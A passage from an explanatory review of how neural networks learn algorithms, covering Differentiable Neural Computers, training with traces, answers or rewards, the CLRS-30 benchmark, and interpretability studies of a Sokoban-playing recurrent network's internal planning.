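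Later experiments make it less likely that the DNC learned a general search, at least with a short planning phase. In *MEMO*, Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020) trained DNCs to find shortest paths of three links in graphs of 20 nodes. When each node had three outgoing links, the best DNC named the first node along the path correctly 97 percent of the time and the second 98 percent. With five outgoing links, these figures fell to 30 and 41 percent, while picking a neighbor at random would give the right first node about 20 percent of the time. The number of three-link paths from a node had grown only from 27 to 125, so a programmed search would take longer but still find the shortest path.

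In *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024) tested whether the ten-step planning phase was to blame. They trained DNCs to find shortest paths on graphs of up to 75 links. Those trained with ten planning steps generalized poorly to larger graphs and worked only when given about 5 to 15 steps at test time. DNCs that received as many planning steps as the graph had links did much better on larger graphs.

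These other networks also behaved more like a program that runs until it has finished. Their accuracy was low with too few planning steps, rose sharply once the number of steps approached the number of links, and stayed high when the researchers allowed more. The networks had apparently found the answer and kept it in memory until they had to give it. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of training had produced different algorithms. If so, the 55.3 percent on the Underground may partly reflect a procedure tied to ten steps.

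The longer planning phase did not always work. Some networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights failed to generalize. Adding a random number of extra planning steps late in training made one of these networks generalize better, while adding a fixed number equal to the random average made little difference. Shamshoum and colleagues suggest that when the number of steps is unpredictable, a network learns to keep its result until it has to answer.

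They also began training a network whose number of planning steps was the square of the number of links, but had to stop early because it took too much computation. This network did even better on large graphs, yet it needed almost the same number of steps whatever the graph's size, which is hard to reconcile with a search that examines links one at a time. The researchers guess that it had learned a very efficient way to represent the graph.

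### A block puzzle learned from rewards

In the block puzzles, the network had no correct answers to imitate. Graves and colleagues named their puzzle Mini-SHRDLU after SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's classic AI program, which used hand-written rules to move blocks according to typed instructions. Mini-SHRDLU has a three-by-three grid and up to six numbered blocks. Each turn, the agent can move the top block of one column to another column, or pass.

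Before its first move, the agent receives up to ten goals. Each goal has a letter as its name and up to six constraints, such as "block 6 is below block 2". The environment then picks one goal at random and repeats only its letter, so the agent has to store every goal.

The agent consists of two DNCs. The policy network produces a probability for each action, and the value network predicts the total reward still to come. The reward at each step is the number of constraints satisfied, with small deductions for impossible moves and a penalty for reaching the goal and then undoing it. Training compares what happened after each action with what the value network had predicted:

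*δ*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ

Suppose the value network predicts a total of 4 before a move. The move earns 2, and the new prediction is 3. Then *δ* is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so the move turned out better than expected, and training makes that move more likely. The actual update also includes the *δ* values from later steps, with decreasing weight.

The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, since it had no simulator or planning routine. The researchers used a programmed tree search to generate goals a given number of moves away, and they arranged the puzzles in lessons of increasing difficulty. The search helped determine what the agent practiced, but the agent never received a solution from it.

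In 20 training runs with a DNC and 20 with an LSTM, only the DNC completed the lessons. A trained DNC solved a large share of the puzzles in the fewest possible moves, solved a few more with extra moves, and failed on some. With ten goals, it found shortest solutions most often when each goal had many constraints. This may be because a goal with few constraints allows many final arrangements, and finding the shortest solution requires choosing the nearest one.

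The researchers then looked for signs of planning. Using data from 800 episodes, they trained a probe to predict the agent's first action from the memory contents for the chosen goal, recorded just after the agent had stored that goal. The probe was right in 89 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for predictions based on the frequency of each action. The agent sometimes took its first action about 60 steps after storing the goal. From this, Graves and colleagues concluded that the DNC had "learned to make a plan".

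The agent stored each goal before the environment had chosen which one it would have to carry out, so the network may have worked out an opening move for every goal as it arrived.

Alternatively, the memory may have held the constraints along with some information about the board, which the agent could see while it received the goals. A probe might predict the first action from these even if the network had not yet chosen one. The 17 percent baseline does not rule this out, because it uses neither the goal nor the board. A better baseline would be a probe trained directly on both. Replacing the memory's contents with those from an episode with a different first move would test whether the network uses its memory to choose the action.

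Even if the network stored its first move, that would be only the beginning of a plan, defined here as a sequence of actions. The researchers also trained probes for the next four actions, but the 89 percent figure applies only to the first. The experiment also doesn't show how the network chose its move. It could have compared the results of several moves, which would be search, or used a heuristic such as first removing whatever sits on top of a misplaced block.

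### Repairs to the design

The DNC's results varied widely between training runs. One of its other tests was bAbI, a set of 20 types of computer-generated questions about short stories. For example, a story might say that John is in the playground and has picked up the football, and the question would be where the football is. The best DNC got 3.8 percent of the questions wrong, but the average over 20 runs was 16.7 percent. On the path-finding questions, which need at most two steps, the average error was 64.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 37.4 points.

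Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking*, traced some of the trouble to three faults in the memory.

One fault is that content lookup compares the key with a whole row, including the data the network wants to retrieve. Suppose a row holds a 1 as its tag and eight more ones as data. A key with only the tag has a cosine similarity of 1/3 with this row, and a row with the same tag but fewer ones as data would score higher. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller mask the unknown part, which raises the similarity to 1 for both rows.

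Another problem was that freeing a row lowered its usage but left its content in place. If the network marks the start of each new sequence with the same tag, a later search can find the old tag as easily as the new one. The fix was to erase a row's content when freeing it.

The third fault was in the link table, which became more blurred with every imprecise write. In a task of copying several sequences repeatedly, a network with the erasing fix hardly used its forward links and relied on content lookup instead. When Csordás and Schmidhuber sharpened the links by raising them to a power and rescaling them, as the Neural Turing Machine does with its weightings, the network used them for every repetition. A network may thus leave a mechanism unused that its designers supplied, and they can only find this out by inspecting the network.

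With masking and erasing, the average error on bAbI fell from 16.9 percent in the researchers' own version of the DNC to 9.5 percent. Sharpening the links made this result slightly worse, although it helped with repeated copying. The best version still got 40.7 percent of the path-finding questions wrong on average.

Enlarging the memory after training also caused problems. It had worked for traversal in 2016, but Shamshoum and colleagues found that expanding the memory from 200 to 1,000 rows reduced accuracy on shortest paths to nearly zero, even for small graphs. They attribute this to content lookup, which spreads some weight over every row. Suppose one row matches the key perfectly, all the others have a similarity of 0, and the lookup strength *β* is 7. The matching row gets 85 percent of the weight in a memory of 200 rows but only 52 percent in one of 1,000. Dividing *β* by 0.65, the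 value that worked in their experiments, raises the share in the larger memory to 98 percent. With this correction, the networks could handle much larger graphs.

Ofner and Kern (2021), in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, suspected that the network fails on long inputs because its controller's internal state gradually drifts to values that never occurred in training. To prevent this, they either compressed the state into a fixed range or added a training penalty that pulled similar states closer together. Both methods could improve results on longer inputs in some tasks, such as sorting and copying. In networks that generalized well, the states often moved in loops, which may correspond to the loops of a program. The findings resemble those of van Rossem and Saxe, whose odd-or-even network began to generalize when its many states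 merged into a few.

### What became of trainable external memory

Graves and colleagues used at most 512 rows and hoped to scale up to thousands or millions, but the computing resources needed for blurred access made this difficult. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) calculated that training a Neural Turing Machine with 64,000 rows on a sequence of 100 steps takes 29 gigabytes of computer memory, mainly because training keeps a copy of the whole table for each step.

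They reduced the time and memory this required by letting each head access only a few rows, typically four or eight, and by recording only the changes. A DNC with 2,000 rows ran more than 400 times faster this way, and it solved all but one of the 20 bAbI question types. A simpler machine with the same kind of access learned associative recall on sequences of up to 10,000 items and then generalized to 200,000.

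Another drawback is that each memory operation depends on the one before, so a computer has to carry them out in order, whereas a transformer can process all the positions of a training text in parallel. Faria and Candido Junior consider this difference a major reason why memory designs have been hard to use at large scale. In their simplified Neural Turing Machine, the head movements depend only on the current input, so they can be calculated in parallel, which makes the machine up to ten times faster than the standard version. But it can't look up memory by content, which is how the DNC found each station's row.

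Transformers, now the dominant architecture, keep part of the DNC's design. Tang and Xie (2026), in *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers*, describe a transformer layer as a DNC that writes each row once, cannot erase or reuse it, finds rows only by content and has no table of links. They present this as an exact equivalence, but the lookup in their proof compares keys with the stored contents themselves. A real transformer compares a query with keys that are separate from the contents, so the description is better taken as an analogy. That separation also avoids the lookup fault that Csordás and Schmidhuber found in the DNC, because the content to be retrieved plays no part in the comparison.

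Some recent systems combine a network with an explicit memory but no longer learn to operate it by gradient descent through blurred reads and writes. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) goes furthest, because people specify its modules mathematically instead of training them. In *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026), a language model learns to include special markers in its written reasoning, each requesting a read or a write at a numbered place in memory. An ordinary program carries out the request exactly, so the model only has to learn what to store and when to retrieve it. The system then deletes the intermediate reasoning but keeps the value it read.

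## Answers, traces or rewards: how much teaching is needed

For shortest paths, a planner gave the Differentiable Neural Computer the correct next link, while in the block puzzles the network received only rewards. The effect of such help is easier to judge on familiar procedures, such as sorting and long addition. To add 96 and 125, a pupil adds 6 and 5, writes 1, carries 1, moves one column to the left and repeats until no digits remain. People can build these steps into a network's weights, demonstrate them, give the network only problems and answers, or reward it for each correct digit.

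### Weights set by hand

Florin Leon, who designed the *Modular Neural Computer*, calculated all its weights from the algorithm, so it needs no training. To sort a list, it keeps a position *i* and a limit *p* in memory, and at each step a controller switches on one of three small networks:

- If *i* is less than *p*, the network puts items *i* and *i* + 1 in order and raises *i* by 1.
- If *i* equals *p* and *p* is greater than 1, it lowers *p* by 1 and returns *i* to 1.
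- If both are 1, it stops.

For the list 9, 2, 5, the limit starts at 3. The first pass moves 9 to the end, and the second compares 2 and 5 and leaves them in place. Sorting the list takes six steps, including those that end each pass, and a list of *n* items takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps. A few network units can compute the smaller of two numbers exactly, as (*x* + *y* − |*x* − *y*|)/2, so the machine sorts any list that fits in its memory.

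People have to repeat this work for every algorithm, and sometimes for every problem. Leon also built a version of A*, a search method that always extends the path with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. Its weights encode the states that the search passes through on one map of seven places. A different map would need new weights, so this version is more like a lookup table than a general search program.

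### Demonstrating every step

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained an LSTM on execution traces, which record every step that a program takes. For addition, the network works on a scratch pad with four rows: the two numbers, the carried digits and the answer. It sees only the digit under a pointer in each row. At every step, it either calls a subprogram or returns to the one that called it. On 96 + 125, the trained network begins like this:

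1. ADD calls ADD1, which writes 1 in the answer row.
2. ADD1 calls CARRY, which moves the carry pointer left, writes 1 and moves the pointer back.
3. ADD calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column left.

After training on addition problems of up to 20 digits, the network added numbers of up to 3,000 digits, the longest tested, without error. It did less well at bubble sort, which sweeps along a list and swaps neighbors that are out of order. Trained on lists of up to 20 numbers, it could sort lists of up to about 60. Beyond that, its sweeps took the wrong number of steps. A plain LSTM trained on the same 1,216 examples failed on lists longer than 25.

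In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017), Cai, Shin and Song suspected that the network's internal state had come to depend on the length of the training lists. They kept the network and changed only the traces. Where a subprogram had looped through the whole list, it now handled one step and then called itself to do the rest. Each call starts with a blank internal state, which carries no record of the earlier steps. After training on lists of two numbers, the recursive version sorted every test list, up to 90 numbers long, while the looped version sorted 6.7 percent of three-number lists correctly.

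Recursion also makes it possible to prove that the network will always be correct. A recursive call to ADD takes a fixed number of steps and depends on only two neighboring columns, so the network can encounter only a finite set of situations, however long the numbers are. Cai and colleagues covered them all with 20,181 addition problems. A network trained on 200 traces, with numbers of at most three digits, got every step right. It will therefore correctly add any two numbers that have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. The looped version also added 5,000-digit numbers correctly in tests, but its internal state carries over from step to step through the whole problem, so no finite set of tests could prove that it will always be correct.

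For bubble sort, a single list of ten numbers covered every situation, but only after the researchers gave the network the result of comparing the two numbers under its pointers instead of the numbers themselves. The network then had to learn only the order of the steps. The method does not work when there are too many situations to check, as with images of handwritten digits.

### Demonstrating only the moves

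The traces in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) leave out subprograms. They record which symbol a head reads, what it writes and where it moves, but not the internal states of the program that produced them. So the network has to learn, for example, to remember a carry. After training on 250 addition traces with numbers of up to three digits, a network added 5,000-digit numbers. When adding two numbers each made up of 5,000 nines, it got all of the about 50 million steps right.

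The traces alone do not explain this success. Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller for binary addition that matches every possible trace for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 internal states, only three more than the correct controller. Most of the networks large enough to represent such a faulty rule still learned a rule that worked on long numbers, and the researchers leave the reason open.

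The researchers also extracted small tables of states and transitions from the trained networks. GPT-6 Astra proved that these tables add and multiply numbers of any length correctly, and the researchers checked the proofs. The proofs apply to the networks themselves only under assumptions about the networks' internal states. The researchers tested these assumptions but did not prove them.

### Hints for thirty textbook algorithms

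Neural algorithmic reasoning is the study of training networks to carry out known algorithms. Its main test is CLRS-30, which *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) introduced. It covers 30 classical algorithms, and each example has an input, an answer and a series of "hints" that describe the algorithm's state after each step. Networks train on inputs of at most 16 items and then have to handle inputs of 64.

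A typical network treats each item as a node and applies the same processing step repeatedly, with the nodes exchanging messages. Training minimizes the error in the answer plus the errors in the hints:

*L* = *L*(answer) + Σₜ *L*(hintₜ)

In Reed and de Freitas's system, the traces contain the actions the network has to take. A hint is only an extra prediction, and the network can compute its answer using other internal numbers. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found signs of this in the benchmark's standard network. Over 1,000 training steps on insertion sort, the error in the answers fell quickly, while the error in the hints hardly changed. They then decoded an answer from the network's internal activity at each processing step. At step 4, the answer was already sorted for 32 of 64 lists, although insertion sort needed at least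 14 steps for each of them.

They call this a shortcut. Although it is not insertion sort, it may still be a sound method, since a network that compares all pairs of items at once could place each item by counting how many items are smaller.

Their own network follows insertion sort more closely. It compares only neighbors, and after every step it forces each node into one of a few discrete states. Trained on lists of 16 items, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128. But it failed even on lists of 16 without an extra training target that described the state of the algorithm's inner loop, so the designers had to build in much of what they knew about insertion sort.

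Some networks also get help during testing. According to *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026), the standard networks tested on a successor to the CLRS-30 benchmark run for exactly as many steps as the textbook algorithm takes on the same input.

### Answers without steps

The best recent results on CLRS-30 come from training without hints. *GraphIR* (2026) reports an average of 76.0 percent for Triplet-GMPNN, a 2022 design, and 89.2 percent for a design it found using language models. *FloydNet* (2026) reached 96.6 percent, with hints on ten of the tasks. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reached 97.2 percent with a single network for all 30 tasks, trained on answers alone.

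Both of these leading networks keep a state for every pair of items. To update the pair (*a*, *b*), they go through every third item *k* and combine the pairs (*a*, *k*) and (*k*, *b*). The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a textbook method for shortest paths, does the same when it checks whether going through *k* shortens the route from *a* to *b*. The designers thus built part of a procedure into the architecture. This update also takes a lot of computation, because 64 items give 64³ = 262,144 combinations in every round.

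Mohsenvand also dealt with the kind of blurring that spoiled the Differentiable Neural Computer's lookups in a larger memory. In one experiment, networks learned to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. On sets of 4,096, a network that used a blurred count was right 42 percent of the time. With the same weights but an exact count, it was right at least 99.96 percent of the time. The network had learned the correct comparisons, and its errors came from the blurred count.

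Some algorithms in the benchmark remain difficult. String matching needs a count that Mohsenvand's network cannot store, and gradient descent does not find the rule for building optimal search trees. Errors in finding strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another) come from cases that are rare in small training graphs.

Hierarchical Attentive Memory, the tree memory of Andrychowicz and Kurach, also learned from answers alone. On lists of up to 32 items, the lengths it trained on, it got 0.04 percent wrong, while an LSTM with attention got 25 percent wrong. It also learned to add binary numbers of those lengths without error, but it made errors on longer ones.

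The layout of the problems may be one reason, because the network received the two numbers one after the other, with the digits of each column far apart. Reed and de Freitas found that layout matters a lot for a plain LSTM. When it read both numbers column by column, starting from the right, and gave its answer at the end, it could hardly add numbers longer than five digits. When it wrote each digit of the answer as soon as it had read that column, it could add numbers of about 2,000 digits. It had seen no traces, but the layout already gave it the order of the steps.

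A network trained on answers can also learn a rule that fails only in rare cases. The Neural GPU, a network from 2015, learned binary addition from about 200,000 problems of up to 20 digits and was correct on random numbers of 2,000 digits. But Papazov and colleagues recount that later tests found errors when a carry has to run through many columns, as in 01111111 + 1. Such long carries are rare in random numbers.

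E. M. Gold proved in 1967 that no learning method can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, however many examples it gets. A learner that is also given traces of the moves avoids this limit. The theorem concerns the whole class of computable functions, so it does not prevent a network from learning a particular one, such as addition.

### Rewards for correct moves

In *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015) trained networks that move a reading head over a tape or grid of symbols. For addition, the two numbers are written one above the other, and the head starts at the top right, but the network gets no instructions about where to move next.

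The network needs reinforcement learning because its head makes definite moves, unlike the blurred heads of the Neural Turing Machine. Suppose the head moves right with probability *p*, where it reads a 1, and otherwise left, where it reads a 0. A blurred head would instead read the average, *p*, which changes smoothly, as gradient descent requires.

A head that makes one definite move reads either 1 or 0, and a small change in *p* affects only how often it reads each. The average reward, *p* *R*(right) + (1 − *p*) *R*(left), still changes smoothly with *p*, at a rate of *R*(right) − *R*(left). But the network has to try both moves to find out each reward. Andrychowicz and Kurach trained the left and right choices in their tree by this kind of trial and error. Traces remove the need for it because they give the correct move, which the network only has to learn to predict.

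Zaremba and colleagues used Q-learning, in which the network estimates the future reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) of making move *a* in situation *s*. After each move, training shifts this estimate toward

*R* + *γ* maxₐ′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

the reward just received plus the best estimate for the new situation *s*′, which a discount *γ* can reduce. A correct digit earned a reward of 1, and the first wrong digit ended the attempt. Only the moves depended on these rewards. The network learned which digit to write by supervised learning from the correct answers, and the researchers also used the number of digits remaining to rescale its estimates.

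Training began with numbers of two or three digits and lengthened them until the network could solve problems of 100 digits. With the researchers' improvements to Q-learning, all ten runs learned addition and also solved problems of 1,000 digits. The runs found three correct routes over the grid. All ten also learned to multiply a 100-digit number by a single digit, but none could do it with 1,000 digits. Rewards were less informative in binary, where a head in the wrong place still leads to the correct digit about half the time. Learning addition took a median of 250 minutes in binary and 21 in decimal.

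Models typically failed because they memorized the length of the training problems. To reverse a string, the head should move right until it meets an end marker and turn back. LSTM controllers trained on strings of up to ten symbols learned to turn after at most ten steps. A simpler controller with no internal state could not count its steps, and it reversed strings of 1,000 symbols in at least nine of ten runs. The LSTMs failed in the same way when the researchers gave them the correct moves during training, so a lack of teaching was not the cause.

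### What the teaching costs

| System | Supplied by people | Task | Longest in training | Longest solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Modular Neural Computer* | All weights | Sorting | No training | Whatever fits in memory |
| Reed and de Freitas | Full traces | Addition | 20 digits | 3,000 digits |
| Reed and de Freitas | Full traces | Sorting | 20 items | About 60 items |
| Cai and colleagues | Recursive traces | Sorting | 2 items | 90 items |
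| Papazov and colleagues | Traces of moves | Addition | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | Step-by-step states | Sorting | 16 items | 128 items |
| Andrychowicz and Kurach | Answers | Sorting | 32 items | 128 items, with a few errors |
| Zaremba and colleagues | Answers, rewards for moves | Addition | About 100 digits | 1,000 digits |

More teaching did not reliably help a network handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. Preventing the network from keeping track of the training lengths mattered more. Recursion does this by clearing the network's internal state at each call, and the simplest of Zaremba and colleagues' controllers had no internal state.

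Traces make learning faster and more reliable. Reed and de Freitas's network sorted lists of 20 almost perfectly after training on eight traces, while a plain LSTM needed more than 250 examples. But each trace comes from a program that already solves the problem, as do the search records used to train some language models. The network also inherits that program's weaknesses. A network that imitates bubble sort needs on the order of *n*² steps, as bubble sort does, whereas the tree memory, trained only on answers, needs on the order of *n* log *n*.

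Training on answers also requires a source for them, and in CLRS-30 they come from running the textbook algorithms. Training on rewards can require less. Zaremba and colleagues calculated their rewards from known answers, but for many puzzles a few lines of code can check whether a position is solved, even without the moves that lead there.

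## Sokoban: a network that learned to plan without being given a planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play it by model-free reinforcement learning. The network had no built-in planning routine, but it solved 99 percent of levels it had never seen. Later researchers trained their own copies and traced much of the procedure behind this result to particular weights.

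### Why the puzzle calls for planning

Each level is a ten-by-ten grid with walls along the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent can step up, down, left or right. Stepping into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free, but the agent cannot pull. It therefore cannot get a box out of a corner, and the level becomes unsolvable if that corner is not a target. A box that reaches a target too early can also block the way for the others. Some of these mistakes become apparent only many moves later, so pushing the nearest box to the nearest target is a poor heuristic.

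A programmed search can solve levels of this size. Even without inner walls, four identical boxes and one agent can be arranged on the 64 inner squares in only about 38 million ways, few enough for breadth-first search to store every arrangement it has visited. The number grows very quickly on larger boards. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, so a fast method for solving every level, which nobody has found, would give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems.

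### A memory in the shape of the board

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose internal state has the shape of the board. Most later work examines a version with three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square. Each layer's numbers form 32 board-shaped grids, called channels.

To update a square, a layer multiplies the numbers in the three-by-three block around it by small tables of weights, called kernels, and combines the results. It uses the same kernels on every square, so whatever it learns about pushing a box to the right applies everywhere on the board. Before each move, the three layers run in order three times, making nine updates, and the final state carries over to the next move. Each update passes information only to neighboring squares, except that every layer also receives an average and a maximum over the whole board.

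Training resembled that of the Differentiable Neural Computer on block puzzles, except that a single network produced both the move probabilities and the predicted reward. The agent received a reward of 10 for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target, and −0.01 at every step.

After a billion training steps on 900,000 levels, the DRC beat several networks with a planning procedure built into their structure. Value iteration networks, which imitate a method that repeatedly updates the value of every position, solved 56 percent of the test levels. ATreeC, which builds a small tree of possible moves, solved 57 percent, and I2A, which simulates future moves with a learned model of the game, solved 84 percent. A deep convolutional network with no memory between moves solved 96 percent, so solving these levels does not require carrying a plan from one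 move to the next.

The shape of the memory mattered, since a similar network with ordinary LSTMs, whose state isn't laid out like the board, solved only 74 percent. As with the Neural Turing Machine, people supplied a memory suited to the task, but here they supplied no operations for looking up or following a path.

Programmed search still solved more of the hardest levels. A nine-layer DRC solved 80 percent of them in under 48 minutes of computing. Levin Tree Search, a programmed search that used a small DRC to suggest moves, solved 94 percent but took ten hours.

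### More time, better play

Guez and colleagues tested whether the network behaves like a planner, without examining how it works inside. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from few examples and make use of extra time. After training on only 10,000 levels, a DRC had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a version with one layer and one update per move. When levels had seven boxes instead of four, the larger network's performance dropped by only 3.5 percent.

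To test whether extra time to compute helps, the researchers held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept updating its state. This raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent but did not help a plain LSTM. The medium and hard levels are those that earlier networks had failed to solve in ten attempts. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six extra steps had the same effect in their own copy of the network.

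| Levels | Solved without extra steps | Solved with six extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% |

An earlier paper from the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), examined where the gain comes from. On levels that the network solves only with the extra steps, it pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. The extra steps help most on levels with long solutions.

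The agent also gains time without outside help. Sometimes it walks in a small circle back to where it stood, without touching a box, although every step costs reward. Across the medium-difficulty levels, the researchers counted 13,702 such cycles, most of which began within the first five steps of a level. Several experiments suggest that the agent paces like this because the network needs the time:

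- Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early cycles.
- When the agent was about to walk in a circle, the researchers held it still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60 percent of levels, it then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps.
- They retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower cost than moving. It used this option in place of many of the circling steps, and the total time spent circling or standing still stayed about the same.

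A small share of the cycles may still be accidents. The experiments also don't show what the network computes during the cycles. A heuristic that needs several updates to settle would benefit from extra time too.

### Reading the plan from the network's state

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained their own DRC and looked inside it for evidence of each of these steps.

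First, they tested whether the network's state contains, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label is "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". For example, the second label is "left" if the next box to leave the square will go left, and "never" if no box will leave it again. The labels become known only after the agent has finished the level.

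The researchers trained probes to predict each square's label from only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. Each probe had just 160 weights. Probes that were also given the surrounding squares did only slightly better, so the network stores the information about a square at that square. Probes given the picture of the board instead of the network's state did far worse, so the successful probes are unlikely to have computed the moves themselves.

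The second kind of evidence is how the labels change. The labels decoded for the whole board form a map of arrows. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, arrows grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, along several routes at once. In one level, they first trace an obvious short route, then switch to a longer one because the short one is impassable. These are selected cases, but the arrows also improved on average over 1,000 levels. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely.

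In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe that decoded the network's planned box movements predicted at least 90 percent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

### Changing the plan

The third kind of evidence is intervention. A probe has a list of 32 weights *w* for each label. To make the network represent a square as "down", for example, Bush and colleagues added the weights for "down" to the numbers *g* stored at that square:

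*g*′ = *g* + *w*

The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Reflections and rotations turned these into 200 levels of each type. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

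| Layer | Agent's way, probe weights | Agent's way, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights got the agent to take the long route surprisingly often, though their success varied widely from one set to the next. Perhaps anything that disrupts the short route leaves the agent only the long one. Still, the probe weights did much better everywhere, and the decoded arrows changed to match the new route.

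Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The more clearly the probes could read a version's plan, the more additional levels that version solved when given extra time to compute. This fits the idea that the extra time improves the plan that the probes read.

Results on hard levels are less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried changing one direction at a time on these levels. On average, the intervention worked in 49.3 percent of cases for box movements and only 7.1 percent for the agent's own. The rates for the same two probes rise to 82.5 and 20.7 percent if a case counts as a success when any of three alternative directions worked without obviously ruining the level. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually went back to a better plan.

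While the agent is pushing a box, its moves follow from the plan for the box, so editing the plan for the agent changes little. This explains why the scores for the agent's movements are low even though the success rates on the handmade levels were over 90 percent. Those levels tested how the agent walks to the boxes.

### How the network builds a path

Probes can locate the plan inside the network, but they don't show how the network constructs it. In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many store future moves in a directly readable form. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the network is set to push a box on that square to the right. Twenty channels store box movements, ten store the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels.

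Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps ten to fifty. This lets the network plan for two boxes that have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the second push until the first one is over. For example, if the first push is to the right and the second is down, the "box right" channel then stops suppressing the short-term "box down" channel, and the second push moves into it.

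The network starts paths at the boxes and targets on the board. Its first set of weights detects these objects and activates nearby path channels for directions that lead away from a box or toward a target.

Other kernels then extend these beginnings. Suppose the "box right" channel is active at one square. A forward kernel activates the same channel one square farther right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel activates it one square to the left, where the box could have come from. Kernels for turning corners pass activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot continue ahead. In effect, these kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game without being given one.

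Walls produce negative values in the path channels. Targets and boxes at the ends of a path do too, which keeps the kernels from extending it too far. At a dead end, the negative value also removes the path that led there, because the same kernels that extend a path carry the value back along it.

The researchers followed this process in a level of 20 by 20 squares. A path grew straight up from the target, turned right at a wall and reached a second wall. The second wall made the values at the end of the path negative, and the negative values spread back toward the turn. This weakened the straight path, so a path that turned nearer the target took over and eventually connected with the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the dead-end path remained and the network planned to push the box through the wall.

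They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making that square positive preserved the path in 85.1 percent of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9 percent for the short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses, including competition between paths.

Short-term channels for different directions at the same square compete. Each strengthens itself and suppresses the others, so a small advantage grows with every update until one direction remains.

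Finally, the network turns the plan for the boxes into moves for the agent. The agent's channels copy each planned push to the square behind the box, where the agent has to stand, and use their own extension kernels to build a path to that square. Four channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and four more spread it over the whole board, where the output layer reads it. After the move, the new image of the board clears the completed step from the plan.

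### One box and two equal routes

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated the competition on a level where a box has two equally good routes to its target. In a simplified version, the box is in row 1, column 1, and the target is in row 3, column 3, with open floor between them. The box can be pushed down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The table lists the squares where each route becomes active, by row and column.

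| Stage | Down first | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the box | Down at (1, 1) | Right at (1, 1) |
| Start at the target | Right at (3, 2) | Down at (2, 3) |
| Extend forward | Down at (2, 1) | Right at (1, 2) |
| Extend backward | Right at (3, 1) | Down at (1, 3) |

Both routes are now complete, but they begin by pushing the box in different directions. Suppose that at the box's square the "down" channel has a value of 1.0 and the "right" channel has 0.9, and that each update doubles a channel's value and subtracts the other channel's old value. Over three updates, "down" rises to 1.1, 1.4 and 2.3, while "right" falls to 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4. The forward kernels can then carry that negative value along the route that starts with "right" and erase that route.

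These numbers are invented, but the kernels in the trained network have the same pattern of positive and negative weights. "Down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie. In the recorded run, both routes were visible before the first move, and only one remained by the time the network chose its second move. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

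### Tests of the mechanism

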